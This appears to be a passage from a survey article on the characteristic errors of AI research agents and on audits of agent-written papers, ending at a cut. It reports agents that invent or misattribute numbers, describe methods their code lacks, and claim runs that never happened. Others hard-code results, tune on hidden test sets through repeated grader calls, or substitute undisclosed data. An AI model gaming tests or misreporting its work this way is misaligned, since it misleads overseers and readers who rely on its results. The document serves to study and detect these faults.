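# Characteristic errors in experiments run by AI research agents

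## How an AI research agent runs an experiment and where errors enter

An AI research agent is a language model that plans an experiment, writes the code, runs it through software tools and reports the result, with little or no human help. Most agents work on machine learning and other computational subjects, where the whole experiment is a program. People who compare agent-written papers with the files behind them repeatedly find the same errors: test data that leaked into training, code that ran but computed something other than what was intended, comparisons with weak baselines, and reported numbers that no run produced. Each error arises at a particular step and shows up in a particular kind of file.

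The usual test of autonomy is whether the system or a person picks the next action. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) counts a system as a research agent if the system makes that choice within at least one stage of research.

### The agent and its harness

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is the software around it that turns some of that text into actions. It executes the commands the model writes, returns the output, stores notes that don't fit in the model's working memory, and applies rules for when to continue or stop. An error rate therefore describes the model and harness together. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models on 15 open research problems, names the harness used with each model. In early trials the agents often quit before finishing, so the researchers relaunched each agent for up to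 five rounds, stopping earlier if it judged its own submission complete.

Besides the paper, a run leaves code, configuration, result files and logs. The most detailed of these is the trace log, a step-by-step record of what the agent did, including runs that the paper doesn't report. Outside readers often don't have access to it. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

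A handful of systems account for much of the evidence on agent errors:

- The AI Scientist covers the whole path from idea to manuscript; version 1 filled in fixed code templates, while version 2 dropped the templates and searches through a branching tree of experiments, according to Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*.
- Agent Laboratory takes a person's research idea through literature review, experiments and report, and lets that person comment at any stage or not at all.
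- MLR-Agent is the staged pipeline that accompanies MLR-Bench, a set of 201 open-ended tasks from machine-learning workshops.
- FARS, which Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, built at the company Analemma, passes each project through separate agents for ideation, planning, experiment and writing, and turned out 166 papers in its first public deployment.
- AutoSOTA, by Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSOTA*, starts from a published paper with public code, reproduces the result and then modifies the code to beat it.
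- General coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code are products for everyday programming; Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave them research topics and short guidelines, and little else.

### One experiment from question to write-up

To test research agents, Luo and colleagues built an artificial task small enough to follow from end to end. Each example is a row of symbols, and each symbol has a shape (triangle, square, circle or diamond) and a colour (red, green, blue or yellow). A hidden rule sorts the rows into "accept" and "reject". The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Suppose an agent is given this task and told to find a better classifier.

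An AI research agent begins with a question, such as whether a small neural network that counts shapes learns the rule better than a standard text classifier, and writes a plan of the runs it needs. The error at this stage is that the agent later departs from the plan without saying so. Zhang and colleagues give two examples: a comparison method that appears in the plan but not in the code, and an ablation (a run with one component removed to see what it contributes) that the agent specified but never ran. An automatic check can miss this. In one submission to *Into the Unknown*, the model Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but its launch script listed them at only one. The agent then built its completion checker from the launch script's list, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started. The FARS harness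 guards against such drift by handing out the plan one item at a time and checking the output of each. Tang and colleagues explain that an agent that controls both execution and reporting can deviate in ways that are hard to detect afterwards.

Luo and colleagues supplied 20,000 rows of data for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The agent should fit the model on the training set, use the validation set to choose between versions, such as a larger and a smaller network, and measure only the final version on the test set, once. An agent that tries forty versions on the test rows and keeps the best one has used those rows to build its method, and can no longer use them to judge that method. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test data influences how a method is fitted or selected, and it inflates the score.

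The agent may also use only a fraction of the rows, or rows it generated itself, without saying so in the paper. Luo and colleagues found a case of this while looking for leakage. They had flipped 30% of the test labels at random, so that a classifier that knew the rule perfectly would score 70%, and one Agent Laboratory run reported 71%. They found no peeking at test data in the code. The agent had tested on a subset of the rows, which the paper did not mention. In a random subset of 1,000 rows, chance alone can move the share of correct labels by almost three points either way, so a score just above 70% on such a subset is unremarkable and nearly worthless as evidence.

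Then the agent writes the code. Python numbers positions from zero, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first symbol of every row. The program still runs, the network learns from the remaining symbols, and the log shows an accuracy of perhaps 81%. An error like this, which produces a plausible but wrong result without stopping the program, is called a silent bug. Reading the code can expose the bug, as can testing the code on a few rows that someone has encoded by hand.

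Suppose the agent repairs the loop, and the network now scores 96.1% on clean labels. To judge that score, the agent needs a baseline, which is an existing or simpler method run under the same conditions. A coin flip scores 50% if the two labels are equally common. Luo and colleagues ran a simple text classifier (TF-IDF, which weights symbols by how often they occur) and got 95.14%. The network therefore beats the coin flip by 46 points but the classifier by only about one. An agent can go wrong here by choosing a weak baseline, by tuning its own method but not the baseline, or by copying the baseline's score from a publication. AutoSOTA avoids the last error by running the original code before changing anything and recording the measured score as iteration 0. It does this because published scores often differ from what the code produces on another machine.

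A metric is the rule that turns predictions into a score. Plain accuracy counts correct rows. Luo and colleagues added two variants: one weights each row by its number of distinct shapes, so that a row with four shapes counts four times as much as a row with one, and the other does the same with colours. The choice of metric can change the score considerably. After the researchers flipped labels among the most colourful test rows, their text classifier scored 66.6% by the shape-weighted measure and 61.6% by the colour-weighted one on identical predictions, so an agent could report only the higher score without misstating it.

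A metric shortcut raises the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Li and colleagues saw more of these shortcuts in early experiments than they had expected, so they wrote a list of prohibitions for AutoSOTA. The agent may not edit the scoring script, hard-code predictions, train on test data, or report the best of several runs instead of their average.

Neural networks start from random weights and process their training rows in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and changing it shows how much of a result is due to chance. Suppose five seeds give the network scores of 93.8, 94.6, 95.1, 95.4 and 96.1%. The average is 95.0%, slightly below the text classifier, but an agent that ran only the last seed would report a one-point improvement. Zhang and colleagues classify an experiment as underpowered if it uses a single seed when the comparison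 depends on chance.

An agent that has all five runs can make a different error by reporting only the best one. A harness may run dozens of variants unattended, then use an automatic rule to choose one for the paper. If the rule is based on test scores, the paper presents a maximum as a typical result. Failed or disappointing runs also tend to go unreported at this point, so the reader cannot tell whether 96.1% came from one attempt or sixty.

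The last step is the write-up. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) distinguish invented numbers, which come from no experiment, from misattributed numbers, which are real outputs in the wrong place, such as a validation accuracy in a column headed "test". The two errors look the same on the page. They accept only machine-written result files and logs as evidence for a number. A figure that appears only in the agent's notes, code or draft does not count, because the agent could have typed it without computing it.

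### Crashes, plausible errors and false reports

A crash stops the program and leaves an error message. It wastes time but misleads nobody, as long as the failure stays on record. An error that leaves a plausible result is worse, because the numbers in the paper may match the log exactly and still be wrong, as with the skipped first symbol. A false report misdescribes the work that was done, and it can occur even when the code works.

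*ScientistOne* (2026), which includes an audit of 75 papers, describes a paper that misreported its own code. The paper presented a scheduling method called STAR, with a compact binary encoding for detecting conflicts and a lightweight approximate cost model. The submitted code instead tracked conflicts with ordinary Python sets and called the full simulator at every iteration. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an agent analysing historical texts reported a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 passages of one kind and 14 of another. The code contained no catalogue, only 10 and 11 features with scores that the agent itself had assigned. An automated grader gave the report full marks without comparing it with the code.

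During a run, an agent can turn a visible failure into a plausible result. In *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce physics papers, agents repeatedly wrote reasonable simulation code that failed or ran too slowly, then produced the required data files from hard-coded values, simplified formulas or hand-fitted curves. Any paper that presents those files as simulation output misreports how the data were produced. A result file alone doesn't show that a simulation produced the data, because a script can write typed-in values to a file as easily as computed ones.

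False reports and silent bugs require different checks. Comparing a paper with its logs catches many false reports but no silent bugs. Rerunning the code reproduces a silent bug, but it exposes a reported score that the submitted code cannot produce. For example, one paper in the *ScientistOne* audit was coherent throughout, but its code crashed when the auditors ran it.

### Why intent stays out of the classification

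The word "fabrication" suggests a decision to deceive, and artifacts rarely show whether there was one. A number with no source in the files may come from a computation that the agent ran but did not save, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues label such cases "not found" rather than fabricated. The model's own explanation is weak evidence, since its stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the output. Unsupported results can also have causes that are more or less innocent. *PRBench* suggests that agents follow instructions less reliably over a long session. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), a writing agent invented ablation studies when a reviewer asked for more of them, and an explicit ban did not reliably stop this until the agent also had enough real experimental results to draw on.

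Auditors compare an agent's statements with records of what it ran. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) counts a response as fabricated if it claims a run was completed when none took place, and as honest if it hedges, states an intention or works the answer out by hand. This criterion doesn't require guessing at a motive. Two automated annotators using it agreed on 25 of 26 suspect responses, and two human experts then confirmed all ten responses still classified as fabricated.

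*SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) applies "fabrication" to cases as different as undisclosed tuning on test labels and a product recommendation that silently omits a falling user-retention figure. Tang and colleagues are narrower in their assessment of FARS. They reserve "violation" for cases that are deceptive or that the artifacts contradict, and treat a thin experiment as an ordinary weakness. Intent would matter for assigning blame or predicting how a model behaves elsewhere. Someone deciding whether to rely on a number benefits more from knowing the step at which it went wrong, because that determines which record to open.

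| Step | Error that belongs there | Record in which it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | Planned runs or comparisons that never happen | Dated plan, set beside the list of runs that started |
| Data split | Leakage; undisclosed subset or synthetic data | Data-loading code; row counts in the logs |
| Code | Silent bug; method that differs from its description | The code, and its output on small inputs with known answers |
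| Baseline | Weak, untuned, copied or missing comparison | Configuration and logs of the baseline's own run |
| Metric | Favourable choice of metric; metric shortcut | Evaluation script with its version history; saved predictions |
| Repeated runs | One seed read as a finding | Result files for each seed |
| Choice of what to report | Best run picked by test score; failed runs left out | Trace log with a count of all runs |
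| Write-up | Invented or misattributed number; account of work never done | Result files and logs, traced to the named experiment |

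## What independent audits of agent-run research have found

Early audits of agent-run research were small. When Beel and colleagues evaluated the AI Scientist in 2025, five of its twelve experiments failed to run, and four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers, according to the summary in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026). Recent audits each cover 117 to 800 papers or runs. All of them found misreported experiments, but the share of faulty papers ranges from 5% to 100%, depending on the agent and on what the auditors counted.

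### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

*Into the Unknown*, the October 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, reports the highest failure rates. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up problems to their own papers. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published this follow-up work. The problems come mainly from quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. One is to determine how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails. Another is to find a way of choosing measurements that reconstructs test functions faster than two existing methods.

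Nine agents each wrote one paper on each of 15 problems, for a total of 135 papers. For each problem, the agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a specification that stated every grading condition, including that each number in the agent's paper must trace to an entry in the logs. The agents had internet access and no time limit, and for six of the problems they had a machine with eight high-end GPUs. Unstated rules and a tight deadline therefore can't explain the failures.

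A submission had to meet three conditions. Integrity required that the paper contain no fabrication or unverifiable claims. Completeness required that the agent supply certain files, such as a plan dated before the evaluation and a training log for each seed. Sufficiency required that the work reach the standard the scientist had set. Each condition consisted of many yes-or-no criteria, which Claude Opus 5 drafted and the scientists then edited. Under strict grading, a submission that failed one criterion failed the whole condition. The judge was also an agent, GPT-6-Astra running in the Codex harness. It graded every paper four times, and a criterion counted as met if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

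No paper met all three conditions. Only one was complete, and none reached the scientist's standard. On integrity, 114 of the 135 failed, for reasons that Lee and colleagues sorted into seven overlapping categories:

- a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers)
- reported numbers that contradict the recorded evidence (85)
- false claims of completed work (68)
- held-out data used in development (23)
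- misleading comparisons or conclusions (21)
- misreported baseline results (15)
- hard-coded results presented as computed (2)

These categories include both minor and serious errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 gradings and found papers that claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten seeds when nine had run. Another paper described a model term that the final simulation never applied. The missing seed is a minor error, but omitting the term meant that the simulation tested a different model from the one the paper described.

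GPT-6-Astra passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3) never passed. The three open-weight models (DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM), which anyone can download, produced 12 of the 15 papers with misreported baselines and both papers with hard-coded results.

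### Single results checked against the code

A verdict on a whole paper doesn't tell the reader how much of it is wrong. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, judged each reported result separately. Their pipeline uses a coding agent, which works in four steps:

1. It extracts every numerical result from the tables and results sections, along with the figure labels, and treats each as a claim.
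2. It reads the code and any existing logs, looking for contradictions.
3. It runs the code for claims that reading alone could not settle.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

A claim can be verified, unverifiable, or a fabrication of data, experiment or result. It is unverifiable if there are no relevant code files or the evidence is insufficient. The type of fabrication depends on whether the mismatch is in the input, the procedure or the reported value. Wrongly coded formulas and typed-in scores both count as experiment fabrication. If a claim has several mismatches, the agent records only the earliest in the order data, experiment, result, so the count for results is probably somewhat low.

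Chen and colleagues ran the pipeline on 144 papers containing 6,978 claims. It verified 50.0% of the claims, left 28.8% unresolved, and classified 21.2% as fabricated. For most of the claims classified as fabricated (16.8% of all claims), the experiment differed from its description.

Six AI researchers confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that the pipeline had flagged in 30 of the papers, a precision of 98.6%, so a flagged claim is very likely a real mismatch. The pipeline's recall, the share of real mismatches that it finds, is unknown because nobody searched the papers for mismatches it had missed. The researchers also tried Codex on the same 30 papers in place of Claude Code, which had produced the published rates. Codex raised more false alarms (its precision was 80.1%), but the human checkers confirmed 270 of its findings, nearly twice as many. The two agents may have divided the papers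 into claims differently, but it seems likely that Claude Code missed many mismatches and that 21.2% is too low.

The 144 papers included 30 each from the AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS, and 54 from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author and some human involvement. At least one fabricated claim appeared in 10.0% of the FARS papers, 43.3% of the AI Scientist papers, 50.0% of the MLR-Agent papers, 59.3% of the papers the conference accepted and 81.5% of those it rejected. The 27 rejected papers contributed about half of all fabricated claims. With fewer of them in the sample, the overall rate would have been well below 21.2%.

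The overall share of fabricated claims makes the accepted papers look better than they are. The pipeline found that 11.7% of their claims were fabricated, but it could not settle another 68.5%. Among the claims it did settle, 37% were fabricated.

### Thin experiments and broken plans

A paper can match its files exactly and still be poor evidence. Zhang and colleagues also checked for this in May 2026, using a set-up they call ResearchArena. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, 117 in all. An automated reviewer scored each paper from the manuscript alone. All three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files.

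An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 on the ten-point scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It gave human submissions to ICLR an average of 5.42. When reviewers could also open the files, scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.86 for Kimi Code and 0.42 for Codex.

The human inspection identified three failure modes. The first, "fabricated results", covers false references as well as numbers or settings that contradict the artifacts. Contradictions with the artifacts appeared in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. The second, "underpowered" experiments, includes those run on one small dataset or with one seed, and was found in 41% of Codex's papers, 26% of Claude Code's and 82% of Kimi Code's. The third, departures from the plan ("plan/execution mismatch"), occurred in 21% of Codex's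 papers, 18% of Claude Code's and 33% of Kimi Code's.

Codex's clean record on contradictions is partly due to caution. It planned 5.7 experiments per paper on average, about half as many as Claude Code, and often presented the result as a pilot study, so it had less to misreport. FARS may also have less to misreport, because it aims for one narrow hypothesis per paper. Its developers, Tang and colleagues, collected 282 volunteer reviews of 140 FARS papers and list narrow experiments and integrity problems among the recurring weaknesses.

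*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, from August 2026, looks beyond computer science, covering 800 runs on 100 tasks in seven scientific fields. In 72.1% of the runs, the research agent's report described a method that the code did not implement, and in 60.5% it contained claims that no run supported. On 50 runs that human experts also reviewed, the grading agent found 81% of the failures the experts had marked, and 85% of the failures it reported were correct.

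### What each rate counts

| Audit | System and models | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues, in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* | AI Scientist, 2024 system | Manuscript with wrong or invented numbers | 4 of 7 |
| Chen and colleagues | AI Scientist, 2024 models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others) | Paper with at least one fabricated claim; fabricated claims | 43.3% of papers; 13.9% of claims |
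| Chen and colleagues | MLR-Agent, 2025 models (o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Same | 50.0%; 50.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents4Science, accepted papers, 2025, models unknown | Same | 59.3%; 11.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Agents4Science, rejected papers, 2025, models unknown | Same | 81.5%; 53.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | FARS, 2026, models unknown | Same | 10.0%; 0.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Kimi Code (K2.5), early 2026 | Paper that contradicts its artifacts | 77% of papers |
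| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code (Opus 4.6), early 2026 | Same | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Codex (GPT-5.4), early 2026 | Same | 5% |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Eight combinations of harness and model, mid-2026 | Run whose report describes a method missing from the code | 72.1% of runs |
| Lee and colleagues | Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | Paper that fails at least one integrity criterion | 90 of 90 |
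| Lee and colleagues | Claude Opus 5.5 | Same | 11 of 15 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Sol | Same | 9 of 15 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-6-Astra | Same | 4 of 15 |

It is tempting to read down the last column and rank the systems. That would be a mistake, because the rates measure different things.

The error rate an audit reports depends heavily on whether it counts papers or claims. A paper counts as faulty if it contains one bad claim, so three of the 30 FARS papers are faulty although only 0.4% of their claims are.

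An audit with a longer checklist will also report a higher failure rate for the same agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues counted 2,376 integrity criteria applied by the judge in *Into the Unknown*, or about 18 per paper. The papers met four out of five of these criteria, yet 84% of the papers failed. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. With 18 criteria, about 60% of its papers would still fail by missing at least one.

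Chen and colleagues put claims that nobody can check in a separate category, whereas Lee and colleagues treat them as breaches of integrity. Under the second rule, half of the claims in the 144 papers would fail instead of a fifth.

The samples differ as well. Chen and colleagues could include only papers with available code, and they balanced accepted and rejected conference papers. Systems whose files are unavailable cannot be audited at all. Other well-known figures come from tests designed to provoke errors. *SciIntegrity-Bench* reports failed or flawed output in 34.2% of 231 runs, all of which gave the agent an integrity dilemma.

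### How far the 114 failures depend on the judge

The figure of 114 failures out of 135 has drawn the most scrutiny, for three reasons. A paper fails if it fails any one criterion, a single AI model gave the verdicts, and that model was also a contestant and ranked first.

Lee and colleagues also report a looser grading, under which a paper passes if it meets at least 90% of the criteria. This allows about one failed criterion per paper and raises the number of passes from 21 to 31, all from the same three agents. The other six agents still have no passes, so strict grading alone does not explain their failures.

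The choice of judge matters more. To validate the judge, Lee and colleagues asked the original scientists to read agent-written papers without knowing which agent had written them. The automated grading agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper had achieved its goal. But the scientists were asked about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, not to trace numbers through the logs, so this agreement is little evidence that the integrity verdicts are accurate.

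Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore regraded 30 of the papers with a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5 in the Claude Code harness, using the official instructions and criteria. The official judge had passed 6 of these papers on integrity, and the second judge passed 12. The second judge passed 7 papers that the official judge had failed and failed 1 that the official judge had passed. If it reversed verdicts at the same rates across all 135 papers, about 84 would fail instead of 114, though a sample of 30 gives only a rough estimate.

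Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The second judge graded 26 of the 30 papers only once, and its verdicts vary between runs. When Lee and colleagues had the same model grade 52 papers four times each, its pass-or-fail verdict on integrity was the same all four times for only 69% of them, compared with 87% for GPT-6-Astra. Nobody has resolved the disputed criteria by hand, so it isn't known which judge is more accurate.

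Did GPT-6-Astra favour itself and its sibling? The regrading gives little support to that suspicion. Claude Opus 5.5 was a contestant too, from a rival company, and it also found the OpenAI agents' papers the cleanest:

| Developer of the agent | Criteria failed, official judge (GPT-6-Astra) | Criteria failed, second judge (Claude Opus 5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 16.7% | 8.1% |
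| Open-weight models | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The second judge was most lenient towards agents from its own developer, Anthropic. It may have favoured them, or the official judge may have been harsh on them, but the sample is so small that the difference could be due to chance.

Two further checks don't depend on an AI judge's opinion of integrity. In ResearchArena, where people inspected the files, OpenAI's Codex also had by far the fewest contradictions. And Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program, with no language model in it, that tries to trace each reported number to the result it describes. It confirmed 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other agents. (These are minimum figures, since the program misses many traceable numbers, and it covered only four of GPT-6-Astra's papers.)

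Claude Opus 5.5 is the exception, meeting 90% of the official integrity criteria even though the program could confirm only 14% of its numbers. The judge used only two or three criteria per paper to check whether numbers could be traced. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked only a few headline values, which Opus 5.5 tends to get right. If so, the agent's four passes make its reporting look more reliable than it is.

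The exact count of 114 is therefore specific to one judge and one grading rule. The OpenAI agents stay ahead in every check so far, and most of the papers fail by either judge's standard. These findings don't show that the agents invent their results wholesale. In a sample of numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled by hand, most of the unsupported ones were misattributed.

### Older and newer models

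*Into the Unknown* offers the best comparison between models because it tested all nine agents on the same problems and criteria. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 met 65% of the integrity criteria, its successor Opus 5 met 60%, and Opus 5.5 met 90%. OpenAI's agents improved from 89% with GPT-5.6-Sol to 98% with GPT-6-Astra. The open-weight models, which were also recent, met between 54% and 65%.

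These differences are between whole agents, not just models, because each developer's models ran in a different harness. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that the harness's completion check much more often failed to run for some Claude-based agents than for others, which may have hurt those agents' results. The sample is also small, at 15 papers per agent.

Results from different audits cannot be compared directly. In one audit, 77% of papers by Kimi Code with K2.5 contradicted their artifacts. Every paper by its successor K3 failed the integrity check in *Into the Unknown*, but that test was harder and stricter, so the results don't show whether Kimi got worse. The low rate for FARS is also hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest that it reflects more advanced models and a more elaborate division of labour between agents, but they could not separate the two, and the models behind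 FARS are not public.

Stronger models appear to fabricate results less often. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, 3 of 100 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 reported results that no experiment had produced, compared with 36 of 100 with Qwen3.7-Max. Other unsupported claims, such as describing a method that isn't in the code, were about equally common across all eight combinations of harness and model. The paper therefore predicts that stronger models are unlikely to eliminate these claims, because nothing requires an agent to check its report against its files.

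GPT-6-Astra's results, published two months later, count against that prediction. The judge found no mismatch between paper and code in any of the model's 15 papers, and only one false claim of completed work. But the agents in *Into the Unknown* worked under written rules of conduct and had up to five rounds to review their work, so the low number of errors may not be due to the model alone.

None of these audits covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model, which were the leading public models in early December 2026. Google's models are the least tested. The only ones named in the audits are Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was one of three models behind the MLR-Agent papers.

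## Preparing the data: leakage, contamination and undisclosed substitutes

An agent can report every number faithfully and still mislead readers if it let test data influence the method (leakage) or used different data from those the paper names. Leakage predates research agents. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage errors, across 30 scientific fields. Agents make leakage harder to contain because they write data-handling code faster than people can review it.

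### How test data get into the method

To prepare data, an agent may rescale each column, fill gaps with typical values, or keep only the most informative columns. Each step computes something from the data, and it leaks information if those data include test rows. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the leak often comes from running `X = scaler.fit_transform(X)` before `train_test_split`, when the scaler should be fitted after the split and only on the training rows. With thousands of rows, rescaling too early usually changes the score very little, because a few test rows barely move an average. Choosing columns by how well they match the labels can distort the score far more if it is done before the split.

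Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard demonstration in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. Each simulated dataset has 50 rows in two equal classes and 5,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the classes, so no classifier can do better than 50% error on new rows. They pick the 100 columns that correlate best with the labels across all 50 rows, and only then run cross-validation, which holds out each part of the data in turn and trains on the rest. The classifier gives each held-out row the label of the most similar training row. Over 50 simulations, cross-validation reported an average error of 3%.

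Chance correlations account for the other 47 points. With 50 rows, an irrelevant column typically has a correlation of about 0.14 with the labels, positive or negative. Among 5,000 such columns, the 100 strongest correlations all exceed about 0.33 in size. In each of those 100 columns, the two class averages lie roughly three quarters of a standard deviation apart, and together these gaps separate the classes clearly. Held-out rows show the same separation because their labels were also used to pick the columns. If the analyst picks the 100 columns again in each round, using only the training rows, the error returns to about 50%.

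Leakage also occurs when duplicate or related records fall on both sides of the split. A medical dataset may hold ten scans per patient, and a random split by scan puts some of a patient's scans on each side, so the model can learn to recognise the patient instead of the disease. Copies of the same case can also land on both sides when an agent duplicates rare cases to balance the classes before splitting the data. Suppose a method is right on 80% of new rows, and 10% of the test rows have an exact copy in the training set that the model has memorised. The method will score 82%, which may be enough to turn a tie with the baseline into an apparent win.

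In time-ordered data, a random split lets a model learn from Tuesday and Thursday and then "predict" Wednesday. An agent doesn't have to do anything unusual for this to happen, since `train_test_split` shuffles rows unless the code tells it not to. A rolling average can leak too: `load.rolling(5, center=True).mean()` averages the current hour with the two before it and the two after it. Agents can avoid these mistakes. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, one agent that was forecasting heating and cooling demand split its data strictly by time and fitted its scaler on the training window only. (Its headline comparison failed for a different reason, a broken baseline.)

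Sometimes an input column reveals the answer the model is meant to predict. To predict which patients will return to hospital, an agent might write `X = df.drop(columns=["readmitted"])` and leave in `readmission_date`, which is filled in only for patients who came back. The code looks correct, and spotting the leak requires knowing what the column means and when the hospital records it.

Answers can also leak through the task's documentation. One task in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* required agents to learn from example data how to solve differential equations. For one equation, the README stated the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent checked that the formula fitted the boundary conditions and submitted it as its prediction without reading the training data. Its error was close to zero, but the graders marked the run invalid.

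Finally, an agent can tune its method on the test set. Competition-style tasks make this easy if they return a score for every submission. In the same study, an agent running GLM-5.2 properly trained classifiers on three network-traffic datasets, then wrote a script that sent one candidate threshold after another to the grading service and kept whichever gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test set. The submission log records 128 calls. The chosen thresholds were as extreme as 0.99992, but the automated judge accepted the submission as valid. The study attributes most of the margin over the published result to this tuning.

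Luck alone can produce a sizeable gain from that many attempts. If 128 versions were all truly 80% accurate and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 83% on average on a test set of 1,000 rows. Luck would contribute less in the GLM-5.2 case, because a single classifier makes overlapping errors at different thresholds. But the search also fits the thresholds to peculiarities of that test set.

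### Test items the model has already seen

Unlike these leaks, pretraining contamination arises before the experiment begins, when the text used to train the language model includes the test items or discussions of their answers. It can occur even if the experiment's code is flawless. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* proposes software that rejects leaky steps when the code calls them, but leaves contamination out of its scope because no rule about the order of steps can prevent it.

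Contamination can distort an agent's experiment. If the agent tests a new prompting method on public mathematics problems, the model under study may reproduce some of the answers from its training data. Both the new method and the baseline then score too high, and the difference between their scores does not reliably predict the difference on unseen problems.

Leakage can also distort a test of the agent itself. *Glasseek* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions by searching the web, separates internal leakage, where the model memorised benchmark material in training, from external leakage, where the agent finds the answers online. To guard against external leakage, its search tool filters benchmark names and known sources of leaked answers out of both queries and results. To measure how often agents reach such material, the study first uses pattern-matching rules to flag searches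 and page requests aimed at known benchmark sites. A language model then checks whether the returned text closely matches the original question, because shared keywords alone are weak evidence of leakage.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* took its tasks from published papers and withheld each paper's findings from the agents. One agent, running Claude Sonnet 5, found the source paper online and described the paper's method as a replicable design. It then used a different method and received full marks because its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the paper's. Since the agent had found the paper, its marks can't show whether it would have reached the conclusion on its own. The open-ended tasks came from papers published in 2024 or later, but this gives limited protection against contamination in models trained after those papers appeared, and the researchers say they cannot fully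 exclude it.

Questions without published answers are a stronger defence against contamination, and they let Lee and colleagues leave internet access open in *Into the Unknown*. Luo and colleagues guarded against it by inventing an artificial task.

### A test with a known maximum score

Luo and colleagues tested whether agents peek at test data using the artificial task described earlier, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes. They took a dataset with correct labels and flipped 20% or 30% of them at random. In half the runs they flipped labels only in the validation and test sets, and in the other half they also flipped labels in the training set. They told the agents that the best known score was 80% or 70%, but not that any labels were wrong. Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2 each completed 20 runs.

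Because the flips are random, nothing in a row of symbols indicates whether its label is wrong, so even a perfect classifier should score only 80% or 70%. In one Agent Laboratory run, a classifier trained on clean labels scored 99.64% on them and 79.79% on a test set with 20% of its labels flipped, very close to the 80% limit.

Five AI Scientist runs reported scores above the maximum: 80.3%, 100% and 100% where the maximum was 80%, and 97.48% and 100% where it was 70%. Chance can explain the 80.3%, because a classifier with no information about the flips might stray from its expected score on 10,000 rows by about half a point. Chance cannot explain the other four scores, which are 20 to 30 points above the maximum.

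So either the classifier had access to the test labels or the score came from other data. Luo and colleagues inspected the code and found no instance of either system accessing the labels. (Both systems do use test scores to choose their best run, which is a separate fault.) The inspection did show that in all five runs the AI Scientist had cut down the supplied data or generated its own.

A random subset of the supplied test rows could hardly have produced a perfect score, because about 30% of its labels would still be wrong. The chance of drawing even 20 rows with no flipped labels is less than one in a thousand at that noise level, and about one in 87 at 20% noise. Unless the subset was tiny, a score of 100% means that the labels were clean, and the supplied test set had no clean version. In two of the three perfect runs, the supplied training rows had clean labels, so the agent may have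 tested on some of those or on rows it had generated. In the third, the training labels were also noisy, so the agent most likely generated new rows and labelled them itself.

A substitution can be detected from the score only if the score is too high. In one run, Agent Laboratory invented a dataset and reported 66%, which raised no suspicion because it was below the 70% ceiling. Luo and colleagues found the substitution in the run's code and logs. Counting this run and the one that scored 71% on an undisclosed subset, agents used data other than the full set they had received in seven of 40 runs. Both systems ran on models that are now old (OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the AI Scientist's code), so the rate may differ for current agents.

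### When the data are not the data in the paper

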